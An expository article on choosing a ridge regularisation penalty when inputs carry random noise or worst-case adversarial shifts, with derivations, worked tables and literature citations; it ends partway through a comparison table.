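# Choosing a regularisation penalty when inputs are perturbed: the U-shaped risk curve and the accuracy cost of robustness

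## Risk, regularisation and disturbed inputs

In statistics and machine learning, regularisation means constraining a model during training so that it predicts better on new data. The most common method adds a penalty, so that training minimises the model's errors plus a number λ times a measure of the size of its coefficients. The model can fit its training data closely when λ is small, but a large λ keeps the coefficients near zero regardless of the data.

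The penalty strength λ also affects how well a model handles disturbed inputs, such as noisy sensor readings or images altered by an attacker. Large coefficients turn small disturbances into large errors, so a stronger penalty gives some protection by shrinking the coefficients, but it also makes the model fit the true pattern less well. Error on new data therefore often falls and then rises as λ grows, in a U-shaped curve.

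### Prediction error and its parts

A predictive model takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a prediction ŷ of a quantity y. For example, an estate agent might predict a sale price from floor area, age and distance to the station. Analysts fit the model on training data, n past cases with known y, and usually score numerical predictions by squared error, (y − ŷ)². Standard risk is the expected squared error on new, undisturbed cases from the same source. The corresponding measure for a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, is clean accuracy, the share of undisturbed test inputs it labels correctly.

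Training error is a poor guide to standard risk. The University of Washington's *Lecture 5* fits house prices at many values of λ. Mean squared error on the training data rises from 0.1093 with no penalty to 0.9991 with the strongest, where the model uses none of its inputs and the error equals the variance of the prices. Training error never falls as λ grows, so an analyst who relied on it would always choose no penalty, even though error on the test data falls at first.

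Suppose that y equals 2x plus random noise, and that four analysts each draw a small fresh sample and fit a line through the origin. Their slopes are 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3. At x = 1 their predictions average 2, the correct value, so the squared bias is zero. The variance, which is the mean squared deviation of the predictions from their average, is 0.625. If each analyst multiplies the slope by 0.8, the average prediction drops to 1.6, which gives a squared bias of 0.16, but the variance drops to 0.40. The sum is 0.56, which is lower than 0.625 even though the predictions are now wrong on average. Halving the original slopes is too much shrinkage, because the variance falls to 0.16 but the squared bias rises to 1.

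Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, decomposes expected squared error at a given input into squared bias, variance and σ². The last term is the variance of the label noise, which no choice of model can remove.

### Ridge regression

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum, ŷ = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and the weights w are its coefficients. Ordinary least squares picks the w with the smallest training error. Ridge regression picks the w that minimises

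(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. (Many texts penalise the sum of squared errors instead of the mean, so their penalty is n times the λ used here.) The method usually carries the names of Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard, who published it in 1970. As Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, note, similar ideas appeared earlier in work on integral equations and ill-posed problems, which is why some fields call it Tikhonov regularisation.

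Why shrinking lowers variance is easiest to see with two strongly correlated inputs, such as floor area and number of rooms. The data contain little information about how to divide the effect between them. Label noise can then push one coefficient far up and the other far down while barely changing the training error, and a fresh sample might push them the opposite way. The penalty discourages these large swings. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) shows that ridge shrinks hardest along the directions in which the training inputs vary least, which is where least squares is most sensitive to noise. However, ridge cannot separate noise from signal, so it also shrinks any real effect along those directions, and the average fitted model moves away from the truth. In Hastie's formulas, bias grows and variance falls in every direction as λ rises.

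He also simulates a case with 100 observations and 54 inputs, where the least-squares coefficients are unbiased but vary greatly. Prediction error is lowest at a penalty above zero, where the coefficients are much closer to the true ones.

The University of Washington works out a simpler case in which the training inputs are uncorrelated and have equal scale. There ridge divides every least-squares coefficient by 1 + λ. The lecture takes d = 10 inputs, n = 20 cases, σ² = 3 and true coefficients with squared length 10. Averaged over new inputs of the same kind, its formulas give these values:

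| Penalty λ | Squared bias | Variance | Sum of the two | Average ‖w‖² of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 11.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 9.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 1.78 | 5.11 |
| 2 | 4.44 | 0.17 | 4.61 | 1.28 |

Standard risk adds σ² = 3 to each sum. The last column comes into play once somebody disturbs the inputs.

### Random noise and worst-case shifts

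A disturbance adds a shift u to a new input x, so the model receives x + u while the correct answer stays y. Perturbed risk is the expected error under such shifts, and perturbation error is perturbed risk minus standard risk. Both depend on where u comes from.

The disturbance may be random. *Lost in Fog* (2026) adds noise of four intensities to the camera images of a driving model and measures how far the predicted path strays from the recorded one. The error grows roughly linearly, by about 5 centimetres for each 10 units of noise, although the mildest level has no detectable effect. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, run the same kind of test on small networks. They train each network once, keep it fixed, and add normally distributed noise to the test inputs, scaled to each feature's spread. Adding noise during training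 would instead change the model. In what follows, random noise has mean zero and variance τ² in each coordinate and is independent of everything else.

An adversary, by contrast, examines the model and picks the shift that does the most harm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph by moving every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record and too small for a person to see. To make such attacks comparable, researchers cap the shift at a radius ε. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, define adversarial risk as the expected error when every new input receives the worst shift within that radius. For classifiers, the corresponding measure is robust accuracy. Adversarial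 risk equals standard risk at radius zero and cannot fall as the radius grows. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) distinguishes the two kinds of test as measuring average-case and worst-case performance.

### Why coefficient size governs sensitivity

For a linear model the effect of a shift is one line of algebra:

w·(x + u) − w·x = w·u.

Shifting an input changes the prediction by the inner product of the shift and the coefficients. This change does not depend on the original input x, so the same shift has the same effect on every case. Doubling all the coefficients doubles the effect.

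With random noise, w·u has mean zero and variance τ²‖w‖². The noise is independent of the model's existing error, so the cross term between them averages to zero and the perturbation error is exactly τ²‖w‖². If w = (3, −4), then ‖w‖² = 25, and noise with variance 0.01 in each coordinate adds 0.25 to the expected squared error.

How far an adversary can move the prediction depends on how we measure the size of u. Three norms are common. The Euclidean norm ‖u‖₂ is ordinary length. The maximum norm ‖u‖∞ is the largest change to any one coordinate, so a cap on it lets the adversary alter every pixel a little. The sum norm ‖u‖₁ is the total of the absolute changes, so a cap on it allows a big change to one coordinate or small changes to several. Zhao shows that the largest possible change in the prediction is ε times the *dual norm* of w. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the maximum norm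 and the sum norm are duals of each other. With w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, a Euclidean adversary can move the prediction by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An adversary with a maximum-norm cap can move it by 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, using the shift (0.1, −0.1), and one with a sum-norm cap can move it by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

Adversarial shifts move a model's output more than random shifts of the same size, and the gap widens with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a model with many coefficients of average size m. An adversary who shifts each of d coordinates by ε in the harmful direction moves the output by εmd. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and for coefficients of equal size the output typically moves by only εm√d. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the attack is therefore 28 times as strong as noise of the same size per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier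 to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its full range.

A linear classifier assigns a class by the sign of w·x + b, where b is a constant, so halving both w and b changes no predictions. The smallest perturbation that can change an input's predicted class is set by the input's distance from the boundary between the classes, which Zhao gives as |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w. Smaller coefficients therefore help only if the score w·x + b does not shrink in the same proportion.

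### Where is the sum lowest?

Perturbed risk has, besides the constant σ², three parts that respond to the penalty. Variance falls as λ grows and squared bias rises. Perturbation error usually falls, because the coefficients get smaller. ("Usually" covers the adversary, who pushes each prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong. The damage then depends on the size of the existing errors too, and a heavy penalty enlarges those.)

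The table above shows the effect of the third part. Without disturbance, λ = 0.1 gives the smallest sum of squared bias and variance among the four penalties, 1.32. If new inputs carry noise of variance τ² = 0.2, each row's sum grows by 0.2 times its last column. The sums become 3.80, 3.22, 2.80 and 4.87, so λ = 0.5 is now the best of the four. When the sensor works perfectly, however, λ = 0.5 gives a sum of 1.78 instead of 1.32. For every model discussed below, the questions are which penalty gives the lowest risk, whether that penalty lies strictly between zero and infinity, and how much accuracy it loses on undisturbed inputs. For ridge regression with random noise, a formula gives the answers.

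The U-curve of risk against penalty strength is easy to confuse with the curve of risk against the number of parameters, because "model complexity" can refer to either axis. Textbooks often plot risk against complexity, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) treats greater complexity and weaker regularisation as the same axis. When complexity means the number of parameters, risk can fall, rise to a peak near the point where the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then fall again as the model grows, a pattern called *double descent*. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) argues that this shape arises from laying two separate complexity axes end to end, each with its own ordinary convex curve. The penalty also affects whether the peak appears. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves for certain linear models that, with the best λ chosen at each size,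 a larger model is never worse.

Risk as a function of λ is better behaved, but it is not guaranteed to be a single U either. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) show in *Regularization-wise double descent* that ridge risk is approximately a sum of U-curves, one for each input feature. When the features have very different scales, these curves reach their minima at very different values of λ, and their sum can have two minima. They found the same shape in image classifiers, including a five-layer network trained on images with 20% of the labels wrong. A search over λ that stops at the first minimum can therefore miss a better one.

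### Other ways to regularise

Ridge is one of several methods that restrain a model, and each has its own number to set.

| Method | What it does | Stronger when |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty, or weight decay in neural networks | Penalises squared coefficients | λ is larger |
| Lasso | Penalises absolute coefficients and sets some to zero | λ is larger |
| Early stopping | Halts training before the fit is complete | Training is shorter |
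| Bandwidth | Averages over training cases near the new input | The neighbourhood is wider |
| Noise on training inputs | Trains on randomly shifted copies of the data | The noise variance is larger |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of a network during training | The share switched off is larger |
| Adversarial training | Trains on worst-case shifted inputs, which in linear regression acts as a penalty | The training radius is larger |

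Some of these come close to ridge itself. Hastie shows that least squares on many noisy copies of the training data approximates ridge regression, with a penalty equal, on the scale used here, to the variance of the added noise. Early stopping resembles ridge because gradient descent, the standard training method, typically starts with coefficients at or near zero and moves them step by step towards the least-squares fit, so stopping early leaves them short of it. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) quantifies the resemblance for an idealised version of gradient descent. Stopping at time t gives an estimation risk at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/t, and at most 1.22 times when both methods are at their best settings.

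Those bounds hold for least squares. In a two-layer neural network, Yilmaz and Heckel found that risk dipped twice as they varied the weight decay, but showed no second dip as they varied the stopping time on the same kind of data. So in a nonlinear model, a good setting for one method is at best a rough guide to the setting for another.

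## Ridge regression with random noise on new inputs

Of the four penalties in the earlier table, λ = 0.5 gave the lowest risk when new inputs had noise of variance 0.2. A short derivation gives the risk at every penalty, and the minimum for this noise variance is at λ = 0.38.

### The three terms

Suppose the n training inputs are free of noise, and their d coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. Each label y is w₀·x plus noise of variance σ², where w₀ is the vector of true coefficients. New inputs come from the same distribution, but random noise of variance τ² is added to each coordinate.

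Two numbers then describe the problem. B = ‖w₀‖², the squared length of the true coefficient vector, measures the strength of the real pattern. V = dσ²/n is the total variance of the least-squares coefficients, and it grows with the number of inputs d and falls with the number of cases n.

Least squares returns w₀ + e, where e is a random error with mean zero and expected squared length V. Ridge multiplies every coefficient by s = 1/(1 + λ), so the fitted model is s(w₀ + e). On average it misses w₀ by (1 − s)w₀, which gives a squared bias of (1 − s)²B, and the random part se gives a variance of s²V. The fitted coefficients have expected squared length s²(B + V), and the noise on new inputs adds τ² times that. Excess risk, meaning perturbed risk minus the unavoidable σ², is therefore

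(1 − s)²B + s²V + τ²s²(B + V).

The standard excess risk is the sum of squared bias and variance, and the last term is the perturbation error. The formula covers only random noise, not worst-case disturbances. V appears in the perturbation error because estimation errors lengthen the coefficient vector. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, pointed out that the least-squares coefficient vector is too long on average. By their formula, its squared length is too large by exactly V on average when the inputs are uncorrelated.

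### Why the minimum lies between zero and infinity

The squared bias is Bλ²/(1 + λ)², which grows with the square of λ near zero, so its slope at λ = 0 is zero. At the same point, the variance has a slope of −2V and the perturbation error has a slope of −2τ²(B + V). A small penalty therefore lowers the risk while adding almost no squared bias. With B = 1, V = 0.2 and τ² = 0.25, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.0001 of squared bias and removes 0.0099 of variance and perturbation error combined.

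When the penalty is very large, s is close to zero and the excess risk is about B − 2sB. This is slightly below B, the excess risk of a model whose coefficients are all zero, because heavily shrunk coefficients still capture a little of the true pattern. So the risk falls as λ moves inwards from either end, and its lowest point must lie in between. The exceptions are the degenerate cases B = 0, where there is nothing to learn and an infinite penalty is best, and V = τ² = 0, where a penalty of zero is best.

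In 1970, Hoerl and Kennard applied the same argument about slopes to the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients, without noise on new inputs. They proved that some positive penalty always gives a smaller error than least squares, even when the inputs are correlated. Their proof also shows that the error keeps falling as the penalty rises from zero to σ²/(na²), where a is the largest true coefficient along any of the inputs' principal directions. Noise on new inputs makes the total fall faster at a penalty of zero, which strengthens their case for a positive penalty.

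Excess risk is a quadratic in s, which means that it has only one minimum. Setting its derivative to zero gives s = B/[(B + V)(1 + τ²)], and hence

λ* = (1 + V/B)(1 + τ²) − 1.

This expands to V/B + τ² + τ²V/B. The first term, V/B, is the best penalty for undisturbed inputs. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) write it as d/n divided by the signal-to-noise ratio B/σ². They prove that it stays optimal for random and correlated training inputs, provided the true coefficients are random and favour no direction.

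B is not known in advance, so the formula alone does not determine λ in practice. Because V/B shrinks towards zero as B grows, Hoerl and Kennard concluded that no fixed positive penalty is certain to help unless the analyst can put an upper bound on the length of the true coefficients. They also thought that such a bound always exists in real problems. This is less of a problem when new inputs are noisy, because λ* is then at least τ². Setting λ = τ² lowers perturbed risk compared with no penalty, whatever the values of B and V.

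### A worked example

Take d = 20 inputs, n = 100 training cases, σ² = 1, B = 1 and τ² = 0.25, so that V = 0.2.

| Penalty λ | Squared bias | Variance | Standard excess risk | Perturbation error | Total excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.139 | 0.167 | 0.208 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.089 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
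| 2 | 0.444 | 0.022 | 0.467 | 0.033 | 0.500 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula gives λ* = 1.2 × 1.25 − 1 = 0.5. On undisturbed inputs, the standard excess risk is lowest at a penalty of 0.2.

The risk curve rises more slowly to the right of its minimum than to the left, so λ = 2, four times the optimum, does no worse than λ = 0. Every penalty between these two gives a lower total risk. At λ = 0 the errors come entirely from the small sample and the noisy inputs, while at λ = 2 nearly nine tenths of the excess risk is squared bias. The advantage of shrinking grows with the noise. Once τ² passes about 0.67, a model that ignores its inputs and always predicts the average label beats unpenalised least squares.

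### The cost on undisturbed inputs

Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the total excess risk from 0.375 to 0.333 when the noise is present. If the new inputs are clean, the same change raises the standard excess risk from 0.167 to 0.200. Once σ² = 1 is added back, the standard risk rises by just under 3%.

In general, the standard excess risk goes up by

[B²/(B + V)] × [τ²/(1 + τ²)]²,

and the reduction in perturbed risk is 1 + τ² times as large. Retuning for modest noise therefore has a gain only slightly larger than its cost, and both are small. At τ² = 0.05, for example, the best penalty rises from 0.2 to 0.26, which costs 0.0019 on clean inputs and saves 0.0020 on noisy ones.

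The balance also depends on how often the noise occurs. Perturbation error is proportional to τ², so if noise of variance 0.25 affects only half of the new inputs, an analyst can put the average value, 0.125, into the formula and get λ* = 0.35. These calculations assume that τ² is known. The section on held-out data measures how much a wrong value increases the error.

The noise raises the best penalty only because the label still depends on the undisturbed input. For example, recording a house's floor area as ten square metres too large does not raise the house's value. If the new houses really did vary more in size, so that the inputs had variance 1.25 and the prices responded accordingly, every penalty's standard excess risk would be multiplied by 1.25 and the best λ would stay at 0.2. Patil and colleagues prove more generally that if the true coefficients are random and favour no direction,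 changing the spread or correlation of new inputs does not affect the best ridge penalty, as long as the labels still depend on the inputs in the same way.

Noise in the recorded inputs breaks that condition, because the best coefficients for those inputs are smaller than the true ones. When the best coefficients for new data are instead larger than those that generated the training data, the fit can need less shrinkage than least squares already gives. In one example, the coefficients that generate the new data are twice those that generated the training data, and the best penalty is negative.

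### Unlimited data and training with noise

As n grows, V goes to zero and λ* falls to τ², so the noise is the only remaining reason to shrink the coefficients. A recorded coordinate has variance 1 + τ², of which only 1 comes from the true value. If τ² = 0.25 and the true value is normally distributed, the best guess for the true value after a reading of 2 is 2/1.25 = 1.6. Dividing the coefficients by 1.25 has the same effect as correcting every reading this way.

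The limit of exactly τ² links ridge regression to adding noise to the training inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, analysed this method for neural networks. It adds a fresh random vector to a training input each time the network receives one. Bishop expands the network's output in powers of that vector and averages over the noise. The term proportional to the noise averages to zero, which leaves two terms of order τ²: the squared slopes of the output with respect to the inputs, and a product of the network's current error and the curvature of its output.

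At the training minimum, the network's output at each input is close to the average label for that input, so the curvature part cancels to this order. Training with noise then amounts to minimising the ordinary error plus a Tikhonov penalty equal to τ² times the average squared slope. The argument requires small noise, a very large data set and a network flexible enough to represent the average label.

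A linear model needs none of these conditions. Its slopes are its coefficients and it has no curvature, so the expansion stops by itself, and averaging over the noise gives

average of (y − w·(x + u))² = (y − w·x)² + τ²‖w‖²

for every training case. The match with ridge that Hastie shows for many noisy copies is therefore exact when the copies are unlimited, with λ = τ² whatever the size of the noise. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, also derive the equivalence and note that it is exact for linear regression.

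Despite the equivalence, the best training noise need not match the noise expected later. In the worked example, training on copies with noise of variance 0.25 gives λ = 0.25 and a total excess risk of 0.360. The minimum risk, 0.333, requires training noise of variance 0.5. The extra noise increases shrinkage, which reduces the variance that comes from having only 100 cases. Some shrinkage would help for this reason even if the new inputs were clean.

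For other models the equivalence is approximate. Wager and colleagues show that in logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability p, the penalty is roughly τ²‖w‖² multiplied by a factor that depends on p(1 − p) at each training case. This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the same noise penalises a prediction of 0.99 about 25 times less than a prediction of 0.5. They compared the approximation with the exact penalty and found it generally accurate, although it is too high near p = 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions.

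In neural networks the curvature part is the weak point of the argument. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, object that it need not cancel. If a network's predictions are too high or too low on average, the noise can reward sharp curvature instead of smoothness. Their experiments on handwritten digits nevertheless fit Bishop's account fairly well:

| Training method | Test error, MNIST | Test error, USPS |
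|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.82% | 5.74% |
| Ridge penalty on the weights | 1.66% | 5.6% |
| Noise on training inputs | 1.33% | 4.85% |
| Penalty on the output's slopes | 1.31% | 4.85% |
| Noise and slope penalty together | 1.19% | 4.6% |

Noise and the slope penalty have almost the same effect, as expected from the theory, and both do better than an ordinary ridge penalty on the weights. The slopes in a network depend on products of weights in successive layers, so penalising the weights is not the same as penalising the slopes. Combining the two methods lowers the error further, which suggests that they are not fully interchangeable, but these error rates are for clean digits and do not measure robustness.

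In an intermediate case, noise becomes a kind of ridge penalty. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) study two-layer networks whose first layer is fixed at random values, so training changes only the output weights. As the number of noisy copies of each input grows, the effect approaches that of a ridge penalty whose strength varies by direction, combined with a changed response function in the hidden units. The derivation assumes very large networks and data sets and relies on an unproved conjecture, but in simulations with 180 copies of each input, the noisy and penalised fits had almost the same error.

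In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop (1995) compared four ways of controlling a network's complexity and recommended the explicit penalty over training with noise for most practical applications.

### Correlated inputs

Real inputs are rarely uncorrelated. The derivation still works if it treats each principal direction of the training inputs separately, because the inputs do not correlate across these directions. Let γⱼ be the variance of the inputs along direction j and aⱼ the true coefficient along it. Ridge multiplies that coefficient by sⱼ = γⱼ/(γⱼ + λ), and the excess risk becomes a sum over directions:

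Σⱼ [ γⱼ(1 − sⱼ)²aⱼ² + sⱼ²σ²/n + τ²sⱼ²(aⱼ² + σ²/(nγⱼ)) ].

The squared bias and variance terms agree with those in Timmermans and Alvarez, who consider clean inputs. The perturbation error has a new factor, 1/γⱼ, which is large in the directions where least squares is least reliable. The badly estimated coefficients do little harm on clean inputs, because new inputs, like the training inputs, hardly vary in those directions. But random noise is equally strong in all directions, so errors in these coefficients affect predictions more when inputs are noisy.

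If each direction could have its own penalty, the best value would be

λⱼ = τ² + [σ²/(naⱼ²)](1 + τ²/γⱼ).

With τ² = 0 this reduces to σ²/(naⱼ²), the value Hoerl and Kennard derived. Ordinary ridge uses one λ for all directions, so the best choice is a compromise between the values for the individual directions. This compromise λ exceeds τ² whatever the correlations, and it approaches τ² as the data grow.

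Suppose two inputs have correlation 0.9 and only one of them affects the label, with coefficient 1. The principal directions are the sum and the difference of the inputs, with variances 1.9 and 0.1. With n = 100, σ² = 1 and clean new inputs, the ideal penalty is 0.02 in both directions. Ridge then keeps 99% of the coefficient along the sum and 83% along the difference. Noise of variance 0.25 on new inputs raises the ideal penalty to 0.27 for the sum and 0.32 for the difference, and the best single value is about 0.29. At that value, ridge keeps 87% along the sum but only 26% along the difference, where the noise has more variance than the inputs.

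Correlation also removes the guarantee that the risk curve has a single minimum. Timmermans and Alvarez found that the equation for the best penalty on clean inputs occasionally has more than one solution. In their simulations, the penalty their algorithm chose was sometimes far from the best one, but the prediction errors of the two penalties never differed by more than one part in 10,000.

### Noise already present in the training inputs

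So far the training inputs have been clean. Often the same imperfect sensor or survey also produced the training data, and then least squares has already done part of the shrinking. Noise of variance τ² in the training inputs adds τ² to their variance in every direction but leaves their average relationship with the labels unchanged. Adding λ to those variances is exactly what ridge does. With unlimited data, the best remaining penalty is therefore

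λ* = (noise variance of new inputs) − (noise variance of training inputs).

When the two are equal, the best penalty is zero. Adding τ² anyway would correct for the same noise twice. In the worked example with unlimited data, it would raise the excess risk from 0.200 to 0.222.

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. For a single input, *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) gives the factor as the variance of the true input divided by the sum of the variances of the true input and the error, which is 1/(1 + τ²) on the scale used here. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) calls this the classical result and cites the standard monographs by Fuller and by Carroll and colleagues. That literature mostly treats attenuation as a bias to remove, because the goal is to estimate the true coefficient, such as the effect of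 an exposure on a disease. Someone who only wants to predict from equally noisy inputs needs the attenuated coefficient.

When data are limited, a penalty is still needed to reduce variance. If the training inputs in the worked example also carry noise of variance 0.25, the best penalty on the recorded inputs is 0.375, compared with 0.2 when all inputs are clean. It is higher because the part of the input obscured by noise acts as extra label noise. This penalty falls towards zero as the number of training cases grows, whereas the best penalty when only the new inputs are noisy falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

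In *Student-Teacher Learning from Clean Inputs to Noisy Inputs*, Hong, Mao and colleagues (2021) trained and tested wide two-layer networks on inputs with noise of variance 0.25. The training objective also pulled each network's hidden units towards those of a second network that saw clean inputs. The lowest test error always came before training had finished, so stopping early, a form of regularisation, helped even though the training inputs already carried the noise.

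Mazare and Ramezani (2026), in *Projection-Regularized Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control*, found a similar limit in control engineering, where a model predicts a system's next outputs from its own noisy past outputs. In simulations of a Boeing 747 with measurement noise only, the best penalty tended to zero when data were plentiful. With random disturbances to the aircraft's motion, a positive penalty was best, and it reduced the error by about 20% when data were limited and the disturbances were strong. This error was the distance to the predictor that noise-free data would give, not the error on noisy inputs, so the result supports the rule only indirectly.

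Researchers disagree about whether to correct for measurement error before predicting. *MEBoost* (2017), a paper on selecting variables when the inputs contain errors, reports Buonaccorsi's argument that the model should fit the error-prone inputs without correction, because future predictions will use them. The paper agrees that in simple linear regression with a large sample, the uncorrected fit predicts at least as well. In its own simulations, though, correction reduced prediction error on both error-free and error-prone inputs. The two findings are compatible because the argument holds for large samples and the simulated methods also had to choose which variables to include.

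Buonaccorsi's argument fails when future inputs come from a different instrument than the training inputs. *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) describes a study that records patients' characteristics with error to save money, while doctors later choose treatments using accurate values. The noise variance of new inputs is then zero, and the rule gives λ* = −τ², a negative penalty that undoes the attenuation.

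Other contamination of the training data can have the same consequence. In *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, Ullah and Welsh (2024) added noise rows, with random inputs and a label of zero, to a training set. Least squares on the enlarged data behaves approximately like ridge on the original data, and each further row increases the shrinkage. Adding a ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients further, and with enough noise rows the best penalty can be negative even when the inputs are few and uncorrelated.

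## Linear regression against a worst-case disturbance

Random noise is as likely to move a prediction towards the true value as away from it, but an adversary who knows the model can make every error larger. In linear regression, this difference adds one term to the risk. The extra term makes the best penalty much heavier, and the best model can even be one whose predictions don't depend on its inputs.

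### The adversarial risk formula

Javanmard and colleagues study linear regression with independent, normally distributed inputs of variance one and normally distributed label noise of variance σ². On an undisturbed case, a model with coefficients w makes the error r = y − w·x. The adversary adds a shift u of Euclidean length at most ε, which changes the error to r − w·u. Since w·u can take any value between −ε‖w‖ and ε‖w‖, the adversary can always increase the size of the error by ε‖w‖. The shift that does this has the full length ε and lies along w, and its sign depends on whether the prediction was already too high or too low. The squared error becomes

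(|r| + ε‖w‖)² = r² + ε²‖w‖² + 2ε‖w‖·|r|.

Over many new cases, r² averages to the standard risk, R. The last term depends on the average size of the error. Here r is normally distributed with mean zero and variance R, and the average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times √R. Adversarial risk is therefore

R + ε²‖w‖² + 2√(2/π)·ε‖w‖√R, where R = σ² + ‖w − w₀‖².

The last part is the cross term, which averages to zero for random noise. Under random disturbances, label noise adds a constant σ² to the risk, whatever the penalty. Under attack, the cross term makes label noise also increase the harm from every unit of coefficient length, because even the true coefficients leave errors for the adversary to enlarge.

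### A worked example with unlimited data

With unlimited data there is no variance, so the best penalty would be zero if there were no adversary to make shrinkage worthwhile. Among all coefficient vectors of a given length, the one that points along w₀ has the lowest standard risk, and for a fixed length the adversarial risk rises with the standard risk. The best robust predictor is therefore s·w₀ for some factor s between 0 and 1. Ridge regression produces this predictor with λ = 1/s − 1.

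Take σ² = 1, true coefficients of length 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Factor s | Penalty λ | Standard risk | ε²‖w‖² | Cross term | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 1.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 1.77 |
| 0.52 | 0.93 | 1.23 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 1.76 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1.77 |
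| 0.2 | 4 | 1.64 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.85 |
| 0 | Infinite | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The adversarial risk curve has the usual U shape, with its minimum where the true coefficients are multiplied by about 0.52. At that point the adversarial risk is 1.76 and the standard risk is 1.23, compared with 2.05 and 1.00 for the true coefficients. Under attack, the true coefficients do slightly worse than a model that always predicts zero.

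Most of the shrinkage comes from the cross term. Without it, the perturbation error would be only ε²‖w‖² and the best penalty would be 0.25, the limit that ridge regression reaches for random noise with τ² = 0.25.

### When the zero predictor is best

As the radius grows, the best factor s falls, and at a finite radius it reaches zero. Write B for ‖w₀‖², as before. A model with a very small factor s has a standard risk of about σ² + B − 2sB, so it gains 2sB over predicting zero. The cross term costs it about 2√(2/π)·ε·s√B·√(σ² + B), which is also proportional to s. The remaining term, ε²s²B, is negligible when s is small. Using the inputs therefore does more harm than good once

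ε ≥ √(π/2) · √(B/(σ² + B)).

Adversarial risk is a convex function of the coefficients, so if a small step away from zero does not lower it, a larger one will not either. In the example, the threshold is 1.253 × √0.5 = 0.886. Above this threshold, the risk keeps falling as the penalty grows to infinity, so the curve has no interior minimum.

The ratio B/(σ² + B) is the share of the label's variance that the inputs explain. If they explain only a tenth of it, the threshold falls to 0.40. Even if they explain all of it, the threshold is only 1.25, however large the true coefficients are. These thresholds are small compared with the length of a typical input when d is large. With d = 1,000, a typical input has length √1000 ≈ 32, so in the example a shift of less than 3% of that length is enough to make the zero predictor best.

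At the other end of the curve, it matters whether the labels are noisy. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, measure the error against the noise-free value w₀·x. For independent inputs of variance one, they find three ranges:

| Radius ε | Best penalty λ |
|---|---|
| Up to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 | 0 |
| Between 0.80 and 1.25 | (ε² − 0.80ε)/(1 − 0.80ε) |
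| √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 or more | Infinite |

In the lowest range there is no trade-off, because the true coefficients minimise both standard and adversarial risk. They make no errors on clean inputs, so their cross term is zero. Shrinking them creates errors, which the adversary enlarges. At ε = 0.5 and B = 1, shrinking them by a fifth raises the perturbation error from 0.25 to 0.29. With noisy labels, the true coefficients already make errors on clean inputs, and a little shrinkage hardly changes the size of those errors, so some shrinkage lowers adversarial risk at any positive radius.

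The noise-free measure also describes an adversary who knows the true pattern but acts before the label noise occurs, for example by tampering with the inputs to a forecast. Label noise then adds only the constant σ² to the risk. In the worked example, this adversary raises the risk of the true coefficients from 1.00 to 1.25, and the best penalty is zero. The adversary in Javanmard and colleagues' analysis sees the label, raises the same risk to 2.05 and makes a penalty of 0.93 worthwhile. An analyst therefore has to decide what the adversary can know as well as how far it can move the inputs.

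### Random noise of the same length

Random noise with variance τ² in each of d coordinates has an expected squared length of dτ². This equals the square of an adversary's radius ε when τ² = ε²/d, which is 0.00025 for ε = 0.5 and d = 1,000. The comparison below uses these values for the example with unlimited data.

| | Random noise | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation error of the true coefficients | 0.00025 | 1.05 |
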